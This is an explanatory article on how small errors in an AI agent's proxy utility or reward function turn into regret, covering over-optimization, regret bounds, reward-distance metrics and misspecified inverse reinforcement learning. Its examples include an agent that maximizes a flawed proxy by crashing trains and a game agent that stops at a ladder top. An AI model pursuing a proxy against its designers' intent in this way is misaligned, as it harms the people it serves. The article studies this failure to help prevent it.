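# How small errors in an agent's utility function grow into large regret

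## Utility, proxy and regret

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome an agent could bring about, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. AI designers rarely have the function they would like an agent to follow. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, call it impractical to capture a complex real-world task perfectly in a reward function. Designers therefore write an approximation, or train one on human judgements, and the agent optimizes that instead. Sometimes this loses none of the utility the designers wanted, but it can lose nearly all of it even when the approximation looked excellent in testing.

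Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the question prominent in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance of human values would contain almost nothing of worth, and that leaving out a single dimension of value, such as the human dislike of repetition, could make a powerful optimizer lose the rest. Whether he is right depends on the kind of error. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives two contrasting cases. Flipping the sign of the whole function is close to a one-bit mistake, and it sends the optimizer to the worst outcome available. But if the values behave like a convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) loss function, a tiny change in the parameters moves the optimum only a little.

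### A junction with four plans

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the terms with a small railway junction. Two trains approach, and an agent controls two switches. It can send both trains straight on, turn only train 2, turn only train 1, or turn both, in which case they crash. The true utility, U, is the value the people concerned place on each plan, which is 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.0 respectively. The agent uses a proxy utility, Û, and its error on a plan x is Û(x) − U(x). In the paper's version, the proxy is correct on the first three plans but gives the crash a score of 1.0.

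Regret is the true utility of the best available option minus the true utility of the option the agent chose:

$$\text{regret} = \max_x U(x) - U(x_{\text{chosen}})$$

An agent that picks the plan with the highest proxy score turns both trains, so its regret is 0.9 − 0.0 = 0.9. The proxy score affects regret only by determining which plan the agent picks.

Machine-learning papers usually write "reward" where decision theorists write "utility", but for a single choice the two words mean the same thing. The papers also tend to define regret for policies, which are rules that give each option a probability. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines regret as the expected true reward of some good comparison policy minus that of the policy under study. This matches the definition above when the comparison policy is "always pick the best plan".

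### Why "small" needs a scale

Utilities have no natural unit or zero, so the size of an error means nothing until the utility function and its proxy share a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows which features of a utility function matter with the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If the walker assigns 5 to carrying the umbrella in any weather, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to walking dry without it, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the three numbers are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, by 4.4 to 4. The choice therefore depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant never changes which option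 has the higher expected utility. U and 100·U + 7 are the same utility function in different units, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are different scales for temperature.

The raw distance between two functions is therefore a bad guide to how differently an agent will act on them. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that R and c·R (for positive c) rank all policies the same way, however far apart their values are. In contrast, ε·R and −ε·R rank policies in opposite orders, even when ε is so small that the two functions are nearly equal. In the junction example, dividing the true utilities by 100 gives 0.009, 0.007, 0.004 and 0. Reversing the signs of these values changes none of them by more than 0.018, but the crash now has the highest score.

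The remedy is to fix the range first. Karwowski and colleagues rescale the true and the proxy reward so that the worst policy earns 0 and the best earns 1 under each. Skalse and colleagues divide regret by the range of the true reward. For finite worlds like the junction, Cross and colleagues use a calibrated scale on which 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 is the best, whether or not any available plan reaches either end. The choice of scale changes the figures somewhat. The crash has a regret of 0.9 on the calibrated scale, but 1.0 after division by the range, because it loses the whole range of utility available at this junction.

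### Small everywhere, small on average, or wrong in a few places

Suppose human signallers have run the junction for years, and one time in 10,000 they turned both trains by mistake. Engineers can choose between the "spiked" proxy from Cross and colleagues and a "blurred" proxy that is slightly wrong on every plan.

| Plan | How often signallers chose it | True utility | Spiked proxy | Blurred proxy |
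|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains straight | 60% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Only train 2 turns | 30% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Only train 1 turns | 9.99% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Both turn (crash) | 0.01% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The uniform error is the largest gap between proxy and true utility over all options, no matter how rare. It is 1.0 for the spiked proxy and 0.05 for the blurred one.

The average error is the root-mean-square gap over options drawn from a reference distribution, which is the distribution on which someone fitted or tested the proxy:

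$$\text{average error} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{reference}}\big[(\hat U(x) - U(x))^2\big]}$$

At the junction, the reference distribution is the signallers' record. For a language model it is usually the base model's own responses, and Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a reward model by its expected squared error on those. They call this arguably the most common formulation of the mismatch. It is also practical, because fitting a reward model to human preferences about the base model's responses is a way to reduce this error. On the signallers' record, the spiked proxy has an average error of √(0.0001 × 1²) = 0.01, against 0.05 for the blurred proxy, so by this measure it is five times as accurate. But the figure depends heavily on the reference distribution. If the engineers had tested all four plans equally often, the spiked proxy's average error would have been 0.5.

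Another way to measure errors is by how much of the world they cover, regardless of their size. Cross and colleagues use a disagreement rate β, the chance that the proxy and the true utility differ on a randomly drawn state. For continuous worlds, they count only differences larger than a tolerance α. An error that is arbitrary but confined to a small share of outcomes is a form of ε-contamination, in which something arbitrary replaces a share ε of the utility or of the outcomes it scores. The spiked proxy is wrong on one plan in four, and on 0.01% of the signallers' record. The blurred proxy is wrong on every plan and on the whole record, but with a tolerance of 0.1 its disagreement rate is zero.

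An agent that maximizes the blurred proxy sends both trains straight and has no regret, while one that maximizes the spiked proxy crashes them. But the spiked proxy has the lower average error on the signallers' record and is wrong on a smaller share of it, so an engineer who compared the proxies by either measure would have installed the spiked one.

Some of these measures limit others. A uniform error of at most δ implies an average error of at most δ, whatever the reference distribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, a proxy that is wrong only on a share ε of the reference distribution has an average error of at most √ε, which gives the spiked proxy's 0.01. An average error of a also limits the uniform error, to at most a/√p, if the reference distribution gives every option a probability of at least p. This limit weakens as the rarest option gets rarer. For the junction it is 0.01/√0.0001 =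 1, which rules nothing out because 1 is the largest error possible on the scale, and the spiked proxy does make an error of that size.

### How hard the agent optimizes

The spiked proxy causes harm only if the agent considers the crash. An agent that picks one plan at random from those the signallers habitually use will almost never consider it, whatever its proxy. Optimization strength is how far the agent shifts probability toward options that score highly on the proxy, and researchers measure it in several ways.

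The simplest is the number of candidates, n. In best-of-n, the agent draws n options independently from the reference distribution, scores each with the proxy, and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1, its choice follows the reference distribution. With the spiked proxy, the agent picks the crash whenever it is among the candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, or about 1% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 10,000.

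Another measure of optimization strength is q, the top fraction of options from which the agent samples, with a smaller q meaning stronger optimization. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the quantilizer, a design by its researcher Jessica Taylor that ranks the options in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. Taylor showed that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, so at most 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. At the junction, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and the spiked proxy crashes the trains once in 1,000 choices, exactly ten times as often as the signallers did.

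KL divergence applies to any agent, however it makes its choices. It is the average, over the agent's own choices, of the logarithm of how much likelier the agent makes each option than the reference distribution does:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. An agent that always sends both trains straight has a divergence of log(1/0.6) ≈ 0.5 nats from the signallers, compared with log(10,000) ≈ 9.2 nats for one that always crashes them.

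For best-of-n, many papers have calculated the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 3.6 nats for n = 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is an upper bound, though the earlier papers had assumed it was exact. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. However large n is, the agent can at most pick the better outcome every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when each outcome is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to repeat one.

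The last measure is a dial, k, that turns smoothly from no optimization to complete optimization. A Boltzmann optimizer starts from a distribution p and multiplies the probability of each option by an exponential of its proxy score:

$$P_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{k \hat U(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\, e^{k \hat U(y)}}$$

The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The same formula also arises in a common way of training language models. Beirami and colleagues note that if training maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, the best policy has this form, with k = 1/β. A smaller β, which means a weaker penalty, therefore gives a stronger optimizer. Karwowski and colleagues use a version of the formula, with the long-run value of an action in place of Û, as one of their two measures of optimization pressure in reinforcement learning.

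Cross and colleagues treat the Boltzmann optimizer as one member of a wider class. Their general definition of an optimizer requires that zero power leave the starting distribution alone, that more power never lower the expected proxy score, and that in the limit all the probability gather where the proxy is highest. None of the conditions mentions the true utility. Starting from the signallers' habits and using the spiked proxy, the formula gives these results at the junction:

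| k | Both straight | Crash | Expected proxy score | Expected true utility | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 1 | 66% | 0.01% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.04% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 21% | 79% | 0.98 | 0.19 | 6.8 |

Up to k = 10, the optimizer mostly shifts probability from the mediocre plans to the best one, and proxy score and true utility both rise, ending within a thousandth of each other. Somewhere between 10 and 100, the exponential weight on the proxy score becomes large enough to outweigh the crash's low initial probability. True utility then collapses while the proxy score keeps rising, so someone watching only the proxy score would not see the failure. Researchers call this over-optimization. With the blurred proxy, which ranks the four plans correctly, true utility never collapses, and at k = 100 the agent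 sends both trains straight more than 99.99% of the time.

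## When the error is small everywhere

The blurred proxy at the junction had some error for every plan, but never more than 0.05, and the agent that maximized it lost no utility. Regret is always limited when the error is small for every plan, and the proof takes three lines.

### Why the loss is at most 2ε

Let ε be the uniform error, x* the option with the highest true utility, and x̂ the option with the highest proxy score, which the agent chooses. Then:

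$$\begin{aligned} U(x^*) &\le \hat U(x^*) + \varepsilon \\ &\le \hat U(\hat x) + \varepsilon \\ &\le U(\hat x) + 2\varepsilon \end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the proxy never underrates an option by more than ε. The second holds because x̂ maximizes the proxy score, and the third because the proxy never overrates an option by more than ε. Subtracting U(x̂) from both ends gives a regret of at most 2ε.

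Two options are enough to reach this limit. Suppose their true utilities are 0.80 and 0.70, and the proxy underrates the better one by 0.05 and overrates the worse one by 0.05. The proxy then scores both at 0.75, and an agent that picks the worse one loses 0.10 of true utility. That loss is exactly 2ε, so no smaller bound can hold in general.

Most proxies do better than the bound, because regret depends on a difference between two errors. Write e(x) for the error Û(x) − U(x). Then:

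$$\text{regret} = \big[\hat U(x^*) - \hat U(\hat x)\big] + \big[e(\hat x) - e(x^*)\big]$$

The first bracket is never positive, so the regret is at most the error on the chosen option minus the error on the best one. A constant offset cancels out of this difference. For example, a proxy that scores every plan 0.3 too high has a uniform error ε of 0.3, so the 2ε bound allows a regret of 0.6, but an agent that maximizes this proxy has zero regret. The regret can't exceed the spread between the largest and smallest errors, and shifting the proxy by a constant can always reduce ε to half that spread.

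If the best option leads every other by more than 2ε, the regret is zero, since any other choice would have regret above the 2ε bound. At the junction, sending both trains straight leads the next-best plan by 0.2, and 2ε for the blurred proxy is only 0.1, so the regret is zero. The crash is 0.9 worse than the best plan, so an agent maximizing a proxy could choose it only if the proxy's error were at least 0.45 somewhere.

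The proof makes no assumption about the number of options or how strongly the agent optimizes, so the bound is the same for four plans as for a trillion. It also covers agents that choose at random or optimize only partway. If an agent moves from one policy to another with at least as high an expected proxy score, over-optimization can still lower the expected true utility, but by at most 2ε. An agent whose expected proxy score is η below the maximum has a regret of at most 2ε + η, so optimizing harder improves the guarantee. An average error of ε gives no such guarantee, as the spiked proxy example showed. The bound is also consistent with Yudkowsky's warning about leaving out a dimension of value, because such an omission can make the error very large on some options.

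### Many decisions in a row

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the proxy reward is within ε of the true reward at every step. For any given policy, the two returns then differ by at most

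$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The three-line proof applies here with policies as the options and expected returns as their utilities. The error in any policy's expected return is at most ε/(1−γ), so the regret is at most 2ε/(1−γ). *Model approximation* (2024), a set of lecture notes, derives the same regret bound in a different way. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves a more general version of the bound on the error in expected return, which also covers errors about how the world responds to actions, and shows that no tighter bound is possible.

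With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1−γ) is 100. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the proxy reward is never off by more than ε = 0.01, the agent can lose up to 2 units of return. But returns can run from 0 to 100, so that loss is 2% of the range, or 2ε. A longer horizon increases the possible loss and the range of returns by the same factor.

This comparison assumes that one policy can get close to the highest reward at every step and another close to the lowest. Where the agent's choices make less difference, a small error in the reward can lose the agent everything it could have gained by choosing well. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025). The agent spends most of its time in a "common state", where the reward is 0. When it manages to leave, it reaches an "instrumental goal", where the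 reward is −1 per step. From there it can reach a "terminal goal", which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state.

Suppose the terminal goal gives a reward of 100, the instrumental goal gives −1, and the agent has a 1-in-98 chance of leaving the common state at each step. A round trip takes 100 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.99 per step. Suppose also that the proxy is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it gives 5 instead of −1. That is an error of 6 on a scale of 101, or about 6%. Under the proxy, the round trip earns 1.05 per step and staying at the instrumental goal earns 5. The agent therefore stays there permanently and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average any policy can produce.

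The 2ε bound still holds, but it is useless because it allows a loss of 12 per step when the best and worst policies differ by only 1.99. An error that is small relative to the largest reward can be three times the range of average rewards the agent can attain.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a bound that looks similar but concerns a different error. Their agent knows the rewards. What it has wrong is the value function, an estimate for each state of the best return obtainable from there. It acts greedily: at each step it picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. If the estimates are within ε of the truth in every state, the agent loses at most

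$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here ε is in units of return, not reward per step. With γ = 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1, an error of 1% of the range of returns is ε = 1, and the bound is 198, nearly twice the highest possible return. An error of 1% in the rewards could reduce the agent's return by at most 2. The greedy agent can lose more because it uses the faulty estimates at every step and can lose 2γε each time. If its rewards are also off by up to α, Singh and Yee's bound rises to (2γε + 2α)/(1−γ).

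*Upper bounds on policy loss*, from the same set of lecture notes, says this bound is quite likely loose, but a two-state example attains it. Suppose an agent can either wait in the first state, for a reward of −2γε per step, or move to the second state, with a reward of 0 for the move and every step after it. The best return from either state is 0. If the estimated values are +ε for the first state and −ε for the second, waiting and moving look equally good. The agent may then wait forever, for a total discounted loss of 2γε/(1−γ).

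### Distances that allow for scale and shaping

A small uniform error is sufficient for low regret but not necessary. Like a change of scale, potential shaping can change a reward function greatly without changing any decision. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum over a whole run, the potentials cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect. With potentials in the thousands, two reward functions can differ by thousands at every step and still rank all policies the same way.

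Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance that is zero between such pairs. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and it has two stages. The first replaces a reward function R with a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Adding a potential to R raises one term and lowers another by the same amount, so all shaped versions of R have the same standard version. The second stage computes the correlation ρ between two standardized rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. It then converts ρ into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.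 The distance doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards because correlation doesn't.

For a single decision such as the one at the junction, the first stage only subtracts a constant, and the EPIC distance depends on nothing but the correlation between proxy and true utility. The choice of coverage distribution then matters a great deal:

| Coverage distribution | Distance of blurred proxy | Distance of spiked proxy |
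|---|---|---|
| All four plans equally likely | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| The signallers' record | 0.11 | 0.03 |

On the signallers' record, the proxy that leads to a crash again looks like the better one. The regret bound that Gleave and colleagues prove makes up for this with a factor K:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K must be large enough that, at every time step, the optimal policies for R and R̂ make no transition more than K times as likely as the coverage distribution does. The agent with the spiked proxy always picks the crash, which has a probability of 0.0001 on the signallers' record, so K is 10,000. With equal weights, K is 4. In larger problems K can be large even with equal weights, because it can reach the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For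 ten states and two actions that is 200, and with γ = 0.99 the factor multiplying ‖R‖₂ and the distance is then 320,000.

EPIC is attractive because calculating it doesn't require knowing how the environment responds to actions, so its upper bound on regret also applies to environments where nobody has trained the agent. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance calculated this way can also give a lower bound on regret in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same reward and no proxy causes any regret.

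Skalse and colleagues had two objections to EPIC. First, its bound on regret is proportional to ‖R‖₂, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies differ very little in return, for instance when shaping accounts for most of the reward. A regret that is small relative to ‖R‖₂ may then be as large as the whole difference between those policies. They prove that there is no environment in which EPIC bounds regret relative to this difference. Second, some pairs of reward functions have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank all policies identically in every environment, so a large distance does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong.

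Their own STARC metrics (for Standardised Reward Comparison) take the environment into account. The standardizing stage removes shaping and also a second harmless change, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering its average. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, paying 1 in both is equivalent to paying 2 in one and nothing in the other. The next stage divides each standardized reward by its size, and the last measures the distance d between the results. For any such metric, Skalse and colleagues prove that

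$$\ell \cdot d(R,\hat R) \;\le\; \frac{\text{worst-case regret}}{\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)} \;\le\; u \cdot d(R,\hat R)$$

where J(π) is the expected true return of policy π, and ℓ and u are positive constants that don't depend on the two reward functions. Worst-case regret here means the largest fall in true return when an agent switches from any policy to one that the proxy scores at least as highly. The upper bound means that a small distance is enough to keep the loss small, as a share of what is attainable. The lower bound means that a large distance always leaves room for some switch that does serious harm. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

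Despite the lower bound, a distant proxy can still lead to a good outcome. If it ranks the best policy first and misorders all the others, a full optimizer loses nothing. To see how well the distances track the regret of full optimizers, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC metric that measured size and distance in the same way, rising to 0.873 with a different measure, which are moderate gains. The bigger practical obstacle is that both distances require the true reward function, which designers seldom have outside benchmarks.

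### How a small mistake about people becomes a large error

Designers who can't write down a reward function may try to infer one from what people do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's preferences produce their actions. One common model assumes that people act optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they choose better actions more often, with a temperature parameter that sets how consistently they do so. Real people fit neither exactly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, for several kinds of mistake, a nearly correct model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function. The paper measures the error in the reward function with a STARC metric, on a scale from 0 to 1.

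They prove that, for any behavioural model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality, even an arbitrarily small disturbance in the observed behaviour can't guarantee an error below any level short of 1. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with a temperature of 1 who values one option 0.01 more than another chooses it 50.25% of the time. With the opposite preference, the person chooses it 49.75% of the time. A shift of half a percentage point in the data therefore reverses the inferred preference, and a smaller shift is enough for weaker preferences.

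The inferred reward is just as sensitive to the discount factor. If the model's discount factor differs even slightly from the observed person's, the inferred reward can be at a distance at or near 0.5 from the true one, which makes the two almost unrelated. This happens because potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only when it uses the person's own discount factor. If the two factors differ by 0.001, a term of 0.001 × Φ(s′) remains, and since Φ can be arbitrarily large, this term can outweigh the real reward. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small mistakes about how the environment responds to the person's actions. A wrong temperature, by contrast, does no harm because it does not change the inferred ranking of policies.

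These theorems rule out guarantees, but they don't estimate how often large errors occur. They allow for almost any reward function, including ones with enormous potentials that no person is likely to have. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of the results, provided the true reward is still among them. Some evidence suggests that the problem is milder in practice. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors, but better models made the errors smaller.

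Learning from people's stated preferences has a related weakness. Researchers commonly show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function on the assumption that people compare only the rewards within each clip. But people also favour clips that end in a promising position. The fitted function then rewards the position itself, which is the mistake in the three-state example. Van Roy describes an agent trained with such a reward function on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped.

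### Why a uniform bound is rarely available

To know that the uniform error is at most ε, a designer must know that the proxy is accurate to within ε on every option the agent could choose, including untested ones. Observed behaviour is poor evidence of this, because a person who always takes the best option reveals nothing about how they rank the others. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A and passes every test while A is reachable. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite.

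Testing the proxy directly has a similar limit. As Skalse and colleagues note, a test set establishes accuracy only on the distribution it came from, and optimizing the proxy moves the agent away from that distribution. If engineers at the junction checked the spiked proxy on 1,000 plans drawn from the signallers' record, they would have a 90% chance of missing the crash, in which case they would measure an error of exactly zero for a proxy whose uniform error is 1.0.

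Assuming smoothness can sometimes limit the error on untested options. If neither the true utility nor the proxy changes by more than L per unit of distance between options, the error on an untested option is at most the error on the nearest tested one plus 2L times the distance between them. This bound is too loose to help at the junction. Plans that differ by one switch are one unit apart, and turning train 1 as well as train 2 lowers the true utility from 0.7 to 0, so L is at least 0.7. Even if the proxy is perfect on every other plan, the assumption allows an error of 1.4 on the crash, which is more than the whole scale. The engineers could bound that error only by checking the proxy's score for the crash.

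## Wrong weights and missing attributes

A designer can't check a proxy utility function on every option, but may know its correct form and be unsure only of the numbers in it, such as the weight a clinic should give to short waiting times relative to thorough examinations. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how changing those numbers changes the chosen option and its true utility. A large change in the chosen option can reduce true utility by almost nothing. But if a weight that should be positive is zero, the agent ignores something people care about, and the loss can be unlimited.

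### Errors near a smooth peak

Suppose the agent chooses a quantity x, and the true utility U(x) is a smooth curve that peaks at x*, inside the permitted range. The proxy is Û(x) = U(x) + ε·g(x), where g is the shape of the error and ε is its size. Let c be the curvature of U at the peak, meaning how fast the slope falls as x increases. At a small distance d from the peak, the slope of U is about −c·d and the utility lost is about ½c·d².

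The agent stops where the slope of the proxy is zero, so the slope of the error must cancel the slope of U:

$$-c\,d + \varepsilon\, g'(x^*) \approx 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \approx \frac{\varepsilon\, g'(x^*)}{c}$$

Putting this distance into ½c·d² gives the regret:

$$\text{regret} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2\, g'(x^*)^2}{2c}$$

When the agent chooses several quantities, the gradient of g (its slope in each direction) replaces g′, and errors cause the most regret in the directions where U curves least. Because ε is squared, halving the error quarters the regret. With ε = 0.01 and both g′ and c equal to 1, the regret is 0.00005. If |g| never exceeds 1, the uniform error is at most 0.01, and the 2ε bound allows a regret of up to 0.02, 400 times as much.

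A flatter peak increases the regret from a given error in the utility function, even though it reduces the regret from a given error in the choice. Being 0.1 away from the best x causes a regret of 0.005 when c = 1 and only 0.0005 when c = 0.1. But the same error in the utility function moves the agent further along a flatter peak, because U falls more slowly away from the best x. If ε·g′ is 0.1, the agent moves by 0.1 when c = 1 and by 1 when c = 0.1. Regret is proportional to c times the square of this distance, so it rises from 0.005 to 0.05.

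The approximation holds only if the error is smooth as well as small and the agent stays near the same peak. A ripple of height 0.01 can be very steep if it is narrow enough, and then only the 2ε bound applies. If U has a second peak far away, 0.01 lower than the first, an error slightly larger than 0.01 can send the agent there. The loss is then 0.01, about as large as the error.

### Splitting one unit of resource

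A simple allocation problem shows both the mild and the severe cases. An agent divides one unit of a resource between two uses, giving x to the first and 1 − x to the second. The true utility is

$$U(x) = w\ln x + (1-w)\ln(1-x)$$

where w is the weight people place on the first use. The logarithm gives each use diminishing returns, and it makes starving either of them completely an infinite loss. Setting the slope to zero gives w/x = (1 − w)/(1 − x), so the best split is x = w. An agent that believes the weight is v chooses x = v, and its regret is

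$$U(w) - U(v) = w\ln\frac{w}{v} + (1-w)\ln\frac{1-w}{1-v}$$

This is exactly the KL divergence of the assumed weights from the true ones, treating each pair of weights as a probability distribution. The table gives the regret when the true weight is 0.5, and its last column expresses that regret in terms of supply. Multiplying the whole supply by m adds ln m to the utility, so a regret of r is as bad as shrinking the supply to e⁻ʳ of its size and then splitting it correctly.

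| Assumed weight | Share left for the second use | Regret | Second-order estimate | Equivalent loss of resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 2% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.32 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 1.61 | 0.48 | 80% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 2.76 | 0.50 | 94% |
| 1 | nothing | infinite | 0.50 | 100% |

For modest errors, the second-order estimate is very accurate and the loss is tiny. The 2ε bound is no help, even in the first row, because any mistake in the weight makes the uniform error infinite. The error at x is (v − w)·[ln x − ln(1 − x)], which grows without limit as x approaches 0 or 1. The agent that assumes 0.55 loses only 0.005 because it chooses an x far from those extremes.

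In the lower rows the estimate is badly wrong because it approximates the curve with a parabola, while the real curve drops to minus infinity. The direction of the mistake also matters. An agent that assumes 0.999 when the truth is 0.5 loses 2.76, but one that assumes 0.5 when the truth is 0.999 loses only 0.69. Giving half the resource to something nearly worthless loses much less than giving almost none to something important. An even split between n uses never loses more than ln n, whatever the true weights are.

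With linear utility, U(x) = w·x + (1 − w)·(1 − x), where x is the share of the resource given to the first use, returns don't diminish, so the best plan is to give everything to the use with the larger weight. If the true weight w is 0.51 and the agent assumes 0.49, it gives the entire resource to the second use instead of the first. This is the worst possible split, but it lowers true utility only from 0.51 to 0.49, a regret of 0.02. If the true weight is 0.9 and the agent assumes 0.55, it still gives everything to the first use and has no regret.

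The regret is therefore zero until the error moves the assumed weight past one half, and then it jumps to |2w − 1|. An error of δ in the weight causes regret of at most 2δ, a bound proportional to the error rather than its square. Solutions to larger linear problems also jump from corner to corner. *Multiple Objective Linear Programming with Interval Criterion Weights* proposes giving each objective a range of weights. A range typically produces a cluster of corner solutions, where fixed weights normally produce one, and the decision-maker picks from the cluster.

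### Flat maxima and equal weights

People can get the numbers in a decision problem quite wrong and still do nearly as well as if they had got them right. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) analysed a yes-no decision task in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* and described the maxima in such problems as "inevitably quite flat".

Suppose an observer must report whether a noisy reading contains a signal. Readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 without a signal or 1 with one. If both answers are equally likely to be right and both mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to say yes above 0.5, which gives the right answer 69.1% of the time. An observer who wrongly treats false alarms as 65% worse than misses will use a threshold of about 1 and be right 67.1% of the time, so this large mistake about the payoffs lowers accuracy by two percentage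 points.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) examined how to combine several pieces of evidence into one score. He compared regression, which chooses the weights that best fit past cases, with cruder methods, including equal weights and random weights with only their signs fixed in advance. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and the actual outcomes.

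| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
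| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Equal weights reached between 74% and 100% of the best possible correlation. They beat the regression in three of the four comparisons, because fitted weights are unstable in small samples. According to Dawes, a regression needs about 15 or 20 cases per variable to beat equal weights. Even the random weights matched or beat the human judges.

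These results depend on the variables being on a common scale and each having the right sign, which a designer of a utility function can't take for granted. They also depend on people having chosen the variables, which Dawes thought was what people were good at. He and a colleague, Corrigan, had earlier argued that good prediction takes only choosing the right variables and knowing how to add them. Wrong weights did little harm in these studies, but the studies don't show that leaving out a variable is also harmless.

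The variables must also not have a strong negative correlation with each other. Dawes gives the example of two scores, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the two scores falls to 0.50, and at −0.8 it is zero. Negative correlations are normal once the plainly inferior options have been removed, because any remaining option that is better in one respect is worse in another.

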